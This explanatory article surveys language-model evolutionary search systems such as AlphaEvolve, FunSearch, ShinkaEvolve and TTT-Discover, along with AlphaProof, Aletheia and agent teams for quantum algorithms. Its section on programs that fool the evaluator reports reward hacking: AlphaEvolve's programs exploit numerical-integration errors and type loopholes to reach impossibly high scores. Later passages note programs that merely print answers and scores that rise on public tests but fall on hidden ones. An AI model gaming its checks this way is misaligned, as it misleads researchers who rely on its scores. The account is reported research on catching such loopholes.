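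For the standard benchmark, FunSearch developed its rule only on problems of the smallest size, and the rule's lead grew on larger ones. The rule therefore passes the functional test for larger problems of the same kind. This does not show that it would work for a different mix of item sizes, and the researchers evolved separate rules for the simulated workloads.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the same loop but relaxes most of FunSearch's limits, as Novikov and colleagues describe.

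| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can rewrite | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with their scores and outputs, plus instructions, equations or papers |
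| Goals | One score | One or several scores |

AlphaEvolve, the 2025 system, uses two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. The models usually propose edits to specific passages instead of rewriting a whole file. They also suggest instructions for future prompts, and these instructions evolve alongside the programs. Scoring programs on several measures often helped even when the researchers cared about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures give the models more varied examples to learn from.

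For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a good object, whereas FunSearch's priority function builds a set directly. Each program gets the best object found so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and its score depends on how good an object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Early programs tend to make big improvements to a crude starting point, while later ones specialise in small refinements.

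This weakens the original reason for searching over programs, because the final object no longer needs a short description. The program is valuable because it searches well, and reading it may explain little about the result. Georgiev and colleagues therefore also used a *generalizer mode*, which searches for one program that works for every size of a problem.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time. On matrix multiplication, they ran it without evolution (the model always started from the same program), without extra context in the prompt, without evolving instructions, with only one function open to change, and with only a small language model. On a geometry problem, they tested it without evolution and without context. Every part made a significant difference, though the results average only three runs per target.

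Georgiev and colleagues found that the value of a stronger model depends on the problem. On a fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so it could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a weaker model sometimes worked better than using only strong ones, perhaps because it added variety.

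### Success rates and a scheduling rule

In its first paper, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on about 75% of problems, improved on them in about 20%, and fell short in roughly 5%. These rates are for problems that suited the method, since each required finding an object that a program could score. External mathematicians suggested many of the problems and advised on how to set them up.

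The improvements also varied in size. For a problem posed by Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered a bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924, a change of less than one part in 100,000. In a packing problem, it fitted 12 hexagons of side 1 into a larger hexagon of side 3.942, when the previous best was a side of 4.

Its best-documented engineering result is a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take more jobs, even if it has processors to spare, so those processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve's rule calculates the share of the machine's free processors that a job would use, *c*, and the share of its free memory, *m*. It then gives the machine the score

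−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the scheduler prefers higher scores. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because both shares are one half. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would use half its processors but only a tenth of its memory. The rule therefore tends to keep the two resources in balance.

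Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it across its data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The team preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task because it performed better and engineers can read and debug it. It is also fairly safe, because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job.

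### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The table gives some examples.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
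| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Exponent for how far the differences between two sets of numbers can outnumber the sums (more is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |
| Energy of 282 electrons on a sphere (less is better) | 37,147.2944 | 37,147.2944 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s under a balance condition (more is better) | 1,160 | 380 |

Records set this way can be short-lived. Mathematicians soon raised the exponent in the third row to 1.1731, using methods closer to those behind the earlier record. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, slightly beat AlphaEvolve's original results for packing circles into a square.

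A match on a solved problem is weaker evidence of discovery than an improvement on an open one, because the language model may have memorised the answer. For several famous inequalities, AlphaEvolve proposed the right type of function within a couple of attempts, apparently because the model recognised the problem. When the researchers posed another solved problem in an equivalent but less familiar form, the model did not seem to connect it with the published answer, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.508, while the true value is about 1.568.

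AlphaEvolve also missed ideas that people find obvious. Its hexagon packing was not fully symmetric, and a person later refined it. AlphaEvolve searched for counterexamples to several conjectures and found none, though the conjectures may be true.

In one case AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake by the researchers. They thought they knew the exact limits of an inequality about polynomials, but AlphaEvolve could not confirm those limits. The researchers had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. Their reasoning required real roots of equal size, so each was either *a* or −*a*, and an odd number of such roots can add up to zero only if they are all zero. The researchers proposed corrected limits, which another mathematician later proved.

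### When a program fools the evaluator

AlphaEvolve optimizes the score, whether or not a higher score means a better answer. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, it had to propose a function, and the evaluator estimated the function's integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions that exploited errors in these estimates and got impossibly high scores.

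For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the average height of a curve between 0 and 1 by checking it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The curve |sin(10π*x*)| is zero at all of these points, so the evaluator computes an average of zero, but the true average is about 0.64. If lower averages score better, a program can score well by producing this curve without solving the problem.

The researchers later avoided the problem by allowing only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which the evaluator could measure reliably. Other loopholes arose when an evaluator checked a condition only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere, or relied on cheap language models that were unreliable judges. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

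In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe programs that get undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but a program can still exploit a flaw in it. The team therefore added a test run before each full experiment and a separate AI agent that checks the set-up for known loopholes.

These failures differ from KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones. KataGo misjudged who was winning, but the rules of Go still determined the winner correctly. If AlphaEvolve's evaluator is wrong, nothing else in the loop separates a discovery from a program that exploits the error. People can still catch the error by checking the finished object separately, as they can with a cap set.

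### Hints from mathematicians

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. Three of their experiments show how much a hint can matter.

One problem concerned *Nikodym sets* in a *q* × *q* grid with its own finite arithmetic. Every point of the grid must have a line through it that lies in the set, except perhaps for the point itself, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points growing roughly as *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible, without describing how to build one, and it eventually found several. For *q* = 10,000, *q* log *q* is about 92,000 and *q*^1.5 is a million.

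In the problem about sequences of +1s and −1s, the running total of the terms at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on must never go above 2 or below −2, for any *d*. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before its progress slowed. It reached 380, still far short of the known maximum of 1,160, after it was given a hint to try sequences in which the term at position *mn* is roughly the product of the terms at *m* and *n*.

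The third problem is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record on its own. After the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, it improved the relevant constant from 2.6571 to 2.6390. This new result relied mainly on that construction.

AlphaEvolve also produced a complicated Nikodym set in three dimensions, which the researchers simplified by hand into a better one. Tao developed the improved set into a separate paper.

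Bäuerle and colleagues studied this kind of exchange with 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Users often began with a clear goal but noticed missing constraints only when they saw early results. The researchers call the repeated revision of a problem in response to results *intentmaking*. It includes learning which questions suit the system. For example, AlphaEvolve did better on sphere arrangements when users asked it to improve both the arrangement and the search method within a time limit than when they asked directly for the best arrangement. The mathematicians found new results and published several papers, but they did much more than state a problem and wait for the answer.

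### Had someone already had the idea?

A new record does not necessarily require a new idea. For two of AlphaEvolve's results, Georgiev and colleagues compared the construction with earlier work.

The first is a *Kakeya set*, which must contain a line in every direction and should have as few points as possible. In a four-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of about

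*p*⁴/8 + 19*p*³/32 + 11*p*²/16

points. After a change of coordinates, it was identical to a published construction except within a three-dimensional slice of the grid, and fairly similar even there. The first two terms of the formula match the published result, so any improvement is in the third. For *p* = 101, that term accounts for about 7,000 points out of 13.6 million.

The main idea therefore already existed. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, and they were impressed that it found such a structure. But the language model may have seen that paper or related ones in training, so the result does not show that AlphaEvolve arrived at the idea independently.

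The second result concerns sets of *N* numbers in arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, where *N* is about √*p*. Each set has a count of the different sums of two of its numbers and a count of the different products. The goal is to find a set that makes the larger count as small as possible. Known constructions achieve roughly *N*^1.5. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve did slightly better.

An analysis by Deep Think, another Google AI system, showed that AlphaEvolve had used complex numbers with whole-number parts, limited their size, and kept only those built from small prime factors. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had used ordinary whole numbers with small prime factors in their original work on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues believe that AlphaEvolve found a similar construction independently.

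They also concluded that its advantage would disappear for large enough *N*. The change depends on log log *N*, which grows so slowly that it is about 2.3 for the sets AlphaEvolve tested and only 5.4 when *N* is 10^100. The evaluator measured these sets correctly, but they were too small to show the long-run behaviour that mathematicians care about.

Both cases fit the researchers' general view that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had the time to look for it. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. AlphaZero's most original chess also seems to consist of new combinations of familiar ideas.

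### Results and uses in 2026

Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Five people are not enough, since they could sit in a circle and each know only their two neighbours. Six is therefore the *Ramsey number* for two groups of three. For larger groups the numbers are much harder to find, but a single arrangement like the circle proves a lower bound. In 2026, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds for seven Ramsey numbers, according to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*.

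That paper applies OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to a similar problem. The task is to fill a grid with 0s and 1s, using as many 1s as possible, so that no three rows and three columns have a 1 at all nine crossings. For three sizes whose exact answers were unknown, OpenEvolve found grids that matched the proven upper bound: 116 for 11 × 21, 121 for 11 × 22 and 132 for 12 × 22. It also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes. Each size cost about $15 to $30.

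The researchers also ran it on seven sizes with known answers, and it found the best possible grid for only four. This suggests that some of the 41 new bounds are below the true maximum. Of the seven programs that produced the three new exact values and the four known ones, two did little more than print a finished grid, so even a search over programs may return one that just contains the answer. The other five used repeating patterns or repeatedly removed and replaced 1s.

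By then, AlphaEvolve had many uses outside mathematics. In an update from May 2026, Novikov and colleagues report that it improved a program for correcting DNA sequencing data, which reduced one type of error by 30%. In a problem about running electricity grids, it helped a neural network find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. It also designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and Google now uses it regularly in designing its AI chips. A logistics company used it to improve its routes by 10.4%. The update describes selected successes, so it does not show how often such attempts fail. In all these examples, as with cap sets and bin packing, a program could measure whether each proposed solution was better than the last.

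## How much the evolutionary loop adds to the language model

An evaluator can also be used without an evolutionary loop, by asking the language model for the same program thousands of times, scoring every answer and keeping the best. If this much simpler method works as well as AlphaEvolve's, the loop contributes little to the results. AlphaEvolve is closed, so outside researchers have mostly tested this on similar open-source systems.

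### Independent sampling is still a search

Suppose a model writes a record-breaking program once in every 1,000 attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 2,000 independent attempts have about an 86% chance of including a success, which the evaluator will identify. This is a crude form of search, in which earlier results don't guide later attempts. The equivalent of a chess network playing without search would be the model's first answer, unchecked. So if independent sampling matches an evolutionary loop, this suggests that the loop's extra steps add little, but it doesn't show that the model could have done as well without search.

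A loop has the advantage when a solution needs several improvements. Suppose it needs three, and the model makes each of them in one attempt out of 20. Only one attempt out of 8,000 makes all three. A loop that keeps each improvement needs about 20 attempts for each, or 60 in all, provided the evaluator gives a higher score for each improvement on its own.

Each attempt within a loop requires the model to process more text, partly because the prompts include earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) re-analyzes 600 logged runs by the amount of text processed, and finds that one evolutionary attempt uses about as much as six independent ones. In the example, the loop's 60 attempts would use as much text as 360 independent ones, which is still far fewer than 8,000. For a solution that takes one step, the loop would use six times as much text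 and gain nothing. When both methods processed the same amount of text, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task. That margin may not be small, since some mathematical records advance by less than 0.001%.

### Two baselines against ShinkaEvolve

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that resembles AlphaEvolve. The comparison used nine problems from AlphaEvolve's first paper, with $20 spent per method on each problem. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

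One baseline was independent sampling, with up to 2,000 programs per problem. The other, *sequential conditioned sampling*, generated 20 programs at a time. Each new prompt included three programs and their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous batch that had run successfully, so a better score did not improve a program's chance of selection. After ten batches, the method started over.

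Of the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and conditioned sampling did so on six. All three methods tied on two problems. The table shows five of the nine.

| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (more is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
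| Smallest triangle formed by 11 points (more is better) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (less is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Exponent for differences against sums (more is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Conditioned sampling is itself a simple loop, because the model sees earlier programs and can build on them. Its results suggest that ShinkaEvolve's elaborate rules for choosing parents added little at this budget. Building on earlier programs may still help, since independent sampling, which cannot do so, had the worst average rank of the three methods.

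The last row is the main exception to the general picture. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, and no other method in the table got past 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to write out the positions of the spheres directly instead of extending a known construction, at least at first. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap could be due to either of these or to its loop. The $20 searches were about equally good overall, but on four of the nine problems, including the last two in the table, none of them matched even the record from before AlphaEvolve.

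Running all three methods cost over $70 per problem, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each. A single run can be misleading. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares other evolutionary systems on a version of the triangle problem. AdaEvolve has the best expected score from a single run, but EvoX scores highest when each system's best of 40 runs is used.

On programming contests, where each method wrote 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight problems out of ten. In ten machine learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in only two, while conditioned sampling did so in six. Both baselines needed an extra step that repeatedly fixed errors, because programs written in one go almost never ran.

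### Changing the problem instead of the search

All the methods reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, which suggests that the way people had set up the problem limited the result. The task is to find a function that minimizes the product of two distances. The first is the distance from zero beyond which the function is never negative, and the second is the same distance for its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The usual set-up builds the function from a fixed family of polynomials, and the search only has to choose a few coefficients.

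Gideoni and colleagues allowed polynomials up to the eighth in the family instead of the fourth, and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. Every method then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. Search had improved the bound by 0.0002, from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the new set-up improved it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much. The search still had to find the new coefficients, but any of the three methods could do that.

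The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert hints, such as using circles of different sizes and placing some in the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description. The same hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because the prompt's writers chose them to address ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. When each system uses its own prompt, differences in their results may therefore come from the prompts as much as from the loop.

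### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during the evolutionary loop. They recorded 121 runs of about 100 steps each, using four open-source systems, five language models and 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were lines that earlier edits had deleted from the program's ancestors. For example, in one run the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few steps later, and then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of the repetition may be useful, since restoring a line can undo a bad change. The 30% figure may also overstate exact repetition because, according to an appendix, it includes lines that differ only in their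 numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

The most common edits adjusted numerical constants. To see how much of a run's progress came from such tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the scores of earlier settings to choose the next one. They changed nothing else and tested only 24 settings per program. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. The researchers compared the result with the best score of the whole run in 15 cases, and tuning matched or beat that score in 13. In one case, the run ended at 0.521 and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

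So a conventional method that uses little compute could often have replaced the later part of a run. But the loop had produced the intermediate programs, so the experiment does not show that this method could also have replaced the earlier part.

Larger changes were rarer but more often useful. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score compared with other edits, and edits that made the code more efficient had 1.61 times the odds. The ratio was 3.58 for adding or removing an outside software library, but this figure is the least reliable because a language model sorted the edits into types, and this was the only type on which it did not agree well with a human checker.

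The path from the starting program to the best one was short, with a median of six edits in mathematics and four in programming. Most of the other programs in a run were dead ends. Six edits are still enough to give a loop a large advantage over independent sampling if each edit is hard to find, as in the three-step example.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs were luck. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score in a run, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored 76% of what the original had. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. This seems too generous, because the program the model was asked to improve may already have scored more than 76% of the original's score.

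A higher score did not always mean a better program. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their scores on the public tests, but on the hidden tests that decide the contest, OpenEvolve's rating rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

### Experiments in which the loop mattered

*CodeEvolve* directly tests what the evolutionary loop adds, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. It compares the full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and with a version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. The full system found the best solution on all nine test problems and had the best average on seven. It was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's original result for packing 32 circles into a square. For 26 circles, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many attempts as the full system to match AlphaEvolve's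 result.

Showing the model two or three other programs helped more than showing it a program's ancestors. Occasionally exchanging programs between separate populations also helped, but letting every population exchange with every other was barely better than no exchange, probably because the programs became too similar.

The same model also scored very differently in different loops. Over three runs with 32 circles, its average was 2.938 in CodeEvolve, 2.849 in OpenEvolve and 2.532 in ShinkaEvolve. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that simple methods do as well as ShinkaEvolve and that the details of the loop hardly matter. A weaker model may depend more on a good loop, and Gideoni and colleagues used Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 models. Alternatively, CodeEvolve's developers may have known how to configure their own system better than the other two.

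The loop made the biggest difference in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), where the model chose what information a learning agent received and what it was rewarded for. On two tasks in a simulated grid, agents trained with independently sampled designs succeeded 2.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, compared with 97% and 76% for agents trained with the best evolved designs. Comparing an average with a best result favors the loop, but even the best of 30 independent designs fell far short on every task.

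*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives a milder example, with programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method could make 64 proposals. Independent sampling gained little after the first few, while evolution kept improving. The comparison gives both methods the same number of proposals but not the same compute, which favours evolution if its prompts are longer.

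### Training the model during the search

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover. Unlike FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, it trains the language model during a run, on the model's own attempts at the problem. This is similar to AlphaZero's self-play training, except that the trained model only needs to work on one problem.

TTT-Discover makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 25,600 in all, and costs about $500 per problem. It chooses which earlier solutions to build on with a rule adapted from AlphaGo's selection rule. The adapted rule uses the best result that has come from a solution instead of an average value, because one excellent answer is enough. Training also favours the best attempts, giving an attempt with score *R* a weight proportional to *e*^(β*R*). A larger β favours them more strongly. If β is 4, an attempt that scores 1.5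 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 1.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the effects of training and of building on earlier solutions separately. The model had to speed up a calculation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The table gives the fastest program's running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Model stays the same | Model trains during the search |
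|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from the same point | 5,352 | 5,274 |
| Attempts build on earlier solutions | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions made the program 2.6 times as fast without any training. Training alone achieved almost nothing, but it helped a great deal when attempts could build on earlier solutions. Only the combination of the two beat the best human. These are single runs on one task, so the exact figures could change, but the differences are large.

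*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on circle packing with a very small model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training the model from a fixed starting program did worse than running an evolutionary loop with no training. Training it within the loop did best, with an average score of 2.35 after 200 rounds, compared with 2.10 after 600 rounds of the loop without training. The trained model also made faster progress on problems it had not trained on, so it had learned something general about improving programs. With a model of 8 billion parameters, training made almost no difference to the score, because the loop came very close to the record with or without it.

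The results in mathematics are less consistent. The next table compares methods on Erdős's overlap problem, where AlphaEvolve made its tiny improvement, and on the first autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how low the peak can be when a function is combined with itself. Lower values are better for both. The last three rows use the same model and the same number of attempts.

| Method | Overlap problem | Autocorrelation inequality |
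|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 |
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |

On the overlap problem, independent sampling with an open model beat AlphaEvolve, while OpenEvolve did not match the human record. On the other problem, an autocorrelation inequality, OpenEvolve beat the human record but independent sampling did not. In both cases OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many of the model's answers were cut off. TTT-Discover did best on both problems, though it did slightly worse than AlphaEvolve on a second autocorrelation inequality.

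Later methods are meant to reduce the computation such training needs or to use it differently. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model that suggests high-level changes, but not the larger model that writes the solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to improve the tools and working methods used in the search.

### Larger budgets and stronger models

Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for much larger budgets. They cite later work on mathematical proofs, in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But a $20 search produces at most a few thousand programs, and FunSearch rarely found its 512-point cap set even with about a million samples per run. Any method would probably have missed it in a comparison that stopped after 2,000 samples.

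Wang and colleagues show that results can depend strongly on how many programs the loop generates. Starting from a circle packing that scored 0.96, OpenEvolve with the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average of 1.10 after 512 programs and 2.13 after 307,200. The best loop design also changed with the length of the run. Keeping a small collection of programs worked better up to about 20,000 generated programs, because the loop showed the model the best ones more often. Beyond that, a small collection stopped improving and a larger, more varied one did better. Pelleriti and colleagues studied runs of about 100 programs each, which were far too short to show this.

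AlphaEvolve's developers compared it with a version without evolution on two problems, and this is still the closest test of the system itself. Nobody has published a test of independent sampling on the 11-dimensional spheres with AlphaEvolve's models, guidance and budget, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 438 and 593 is due to the loop.

Most of these experiments also used models that were small or have since been surpassed. A stronger model might make several improvements in one attempt, leaving less for the loop to add. But it might also make better use of the earlier programs it is shown, which would make the loop more valuable.

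## Mathematical discovery by language models without a fixed search algorithm

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people wrote the loop that selects which earlier programs the model is given next. The amount of search programmed around the model varies more widely among AI systems that have found mathematical proofs. AlphaProof uses a tree search much like AlphaZero's, while some general models have found proofs when given little more than a problem and a prompt.

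### AlphaProof's search over proof steps

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An unfinished proof consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. AlphaProof enters a command called a *tactic*, and Lean either rejects it or returns the new goals. Lean therefore acts as the simulator, as the rules do in chess.

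*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, whose network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tactic can be almost any line of text, so the tree search examines only a sample, as AlphaTensor's does. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proofs, the value of the split depends on the part with the longest proof. A split into parts of 10 and 3 steps therefore counts as worse than one into parts of 7 and 6, although both add up to 13. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

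AlphaProof's network first learned from mathematical text, code and about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. Its main training used 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about 1 million problems. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains its network on them. The table shows the share of problems solved in two sets: past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. It lists computing time for one of Google's AI chips.

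| Method | Computing time per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 10 percentage points on the IMO problems, and training on variants added up to 15 more. The results for search alone stop at 12 hours, so we can't tell how many of those extra problems a 500-day search would have solved.

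At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that did not involve geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones. The problems were a hard test of AlphaProof's ability, but they already had solutions, so it proved no new theorems.

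A year later, Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, reached gold-medal standard at the IMO (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without using Lean.

### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Aletheia, a research agent that DeepMind introduced in February 2026, runs Deep Think in a short loop. The model writes a solution, and a verifier that also works in ordinary language checks it for flaws. The model then revises the solution if the flaws are small or starts again if they are serious. It can also report that it has failed. People designed this loop, but the model chooses the mathematical approach, and no value network scores partial proofs.

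The loop seems to help. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46%, while Deep Think alone peaked at about 38% even with much more computation. But Aletheia can also search the web, so the loop was not the only difference.

In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers passed each stage of checking.

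| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark clearly right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 (68.5%) were wrong even though they had passed Aletheia's verifier. Another 50 were correct only because the problem was badly worded or Aletheia had misread it. The remaining 13 (6.5%) were useful, and they covered just under 2% of the 700 problems.

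Nine of the 13 useful answers were to problems that had already been solved. Aletheia had found five of these solutions in the literature and had apparently worked out the other four itself, though it may have absorbed them in training. The count of new answers was once as high as nine, but it fell as the team searched the literature and consulted experts, which took longer than checking the mathematics. Feng and colleagues conclude that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard, and that none of the four new answers would make a research paper on its own.

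Aletheia did better on other tasks. Without human intervention, it wrote a paper on a question in arithmetic geometry that its developers rate as publishable. It also took part in First Proof, a test in which eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs and that experts judged about five proofs from an internal OpenAI model correct. OpenAI says in its *first proof submissions* that its model ran with limited human supervision, though staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry. The two systems used different models, so their similar scores don't show how much Aletheia's loop contributed.

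### Agent teams that organise their own search

In November 2026 DeepMind published results from teams of Gemini 4 agents that looked for quantum algorithms needing fewer computational resources. AlphaEvolve tests each candidate by running it, but neither ordinary computers nor today's quantum processors can run most of these algorithms at full size. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., 2026), the agents therefore had to prove each program's correctness and resource requirements in Lean.

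The researchers wrote the specification for each problem and gave the agents general instructions to reduce the cost, but suggested no ideas for particular problems. They imposed no common search method. Some researchers set up a single agent, and others set up a hierarchy of agents for different parts of the problem. The teams shared a wiki of verified programs, reusable proofs and notes on dead ends. Agents from each team also met in a virtual conference every four hours, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026).

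Cost here means the number of qubits (the basic units of quantum information) multiplied by the number of T gates, which are operations that require many resources on error-corrected machines.

| Task | Cost reduction | Main source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | 290 times | Search among circuits that ordinary computers can test |
| Simulating a particle that heats fusion fuel | 11.8 times | Handling electric forces by the electrons' positions instead of their momenta |
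| Simulating a light-sensitive molecule | 8.22 times | Cheaper ways to load coordinates and calculate forces |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.49 times | A mixture of two ways of storing data |

A fifth task concerned a version of Grover's quantum search algorithm that makes several queries at once. The agents reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

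For arcsine, the agents first considered only circuits that an ordinary computer could test in seconds. This stage reduced the cost by a factor of about 260. Lifting the restriction and relying on Lean reduced it by only another 11%. The largest improvement in the table therefore came mostly from the kind of fast testing that AlphaEvolve uses.

Every part of the fusion result needed proof. The published method allowed for arrangements of electrons that physics forbids, which made the simulation take more steps. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a grid where at most two can occupy the same point, and uses this limit to reduce the number of steps by a factor of 12.8. Each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates, but the program uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together, the three changes give roughly the 11.8-fold reduction.

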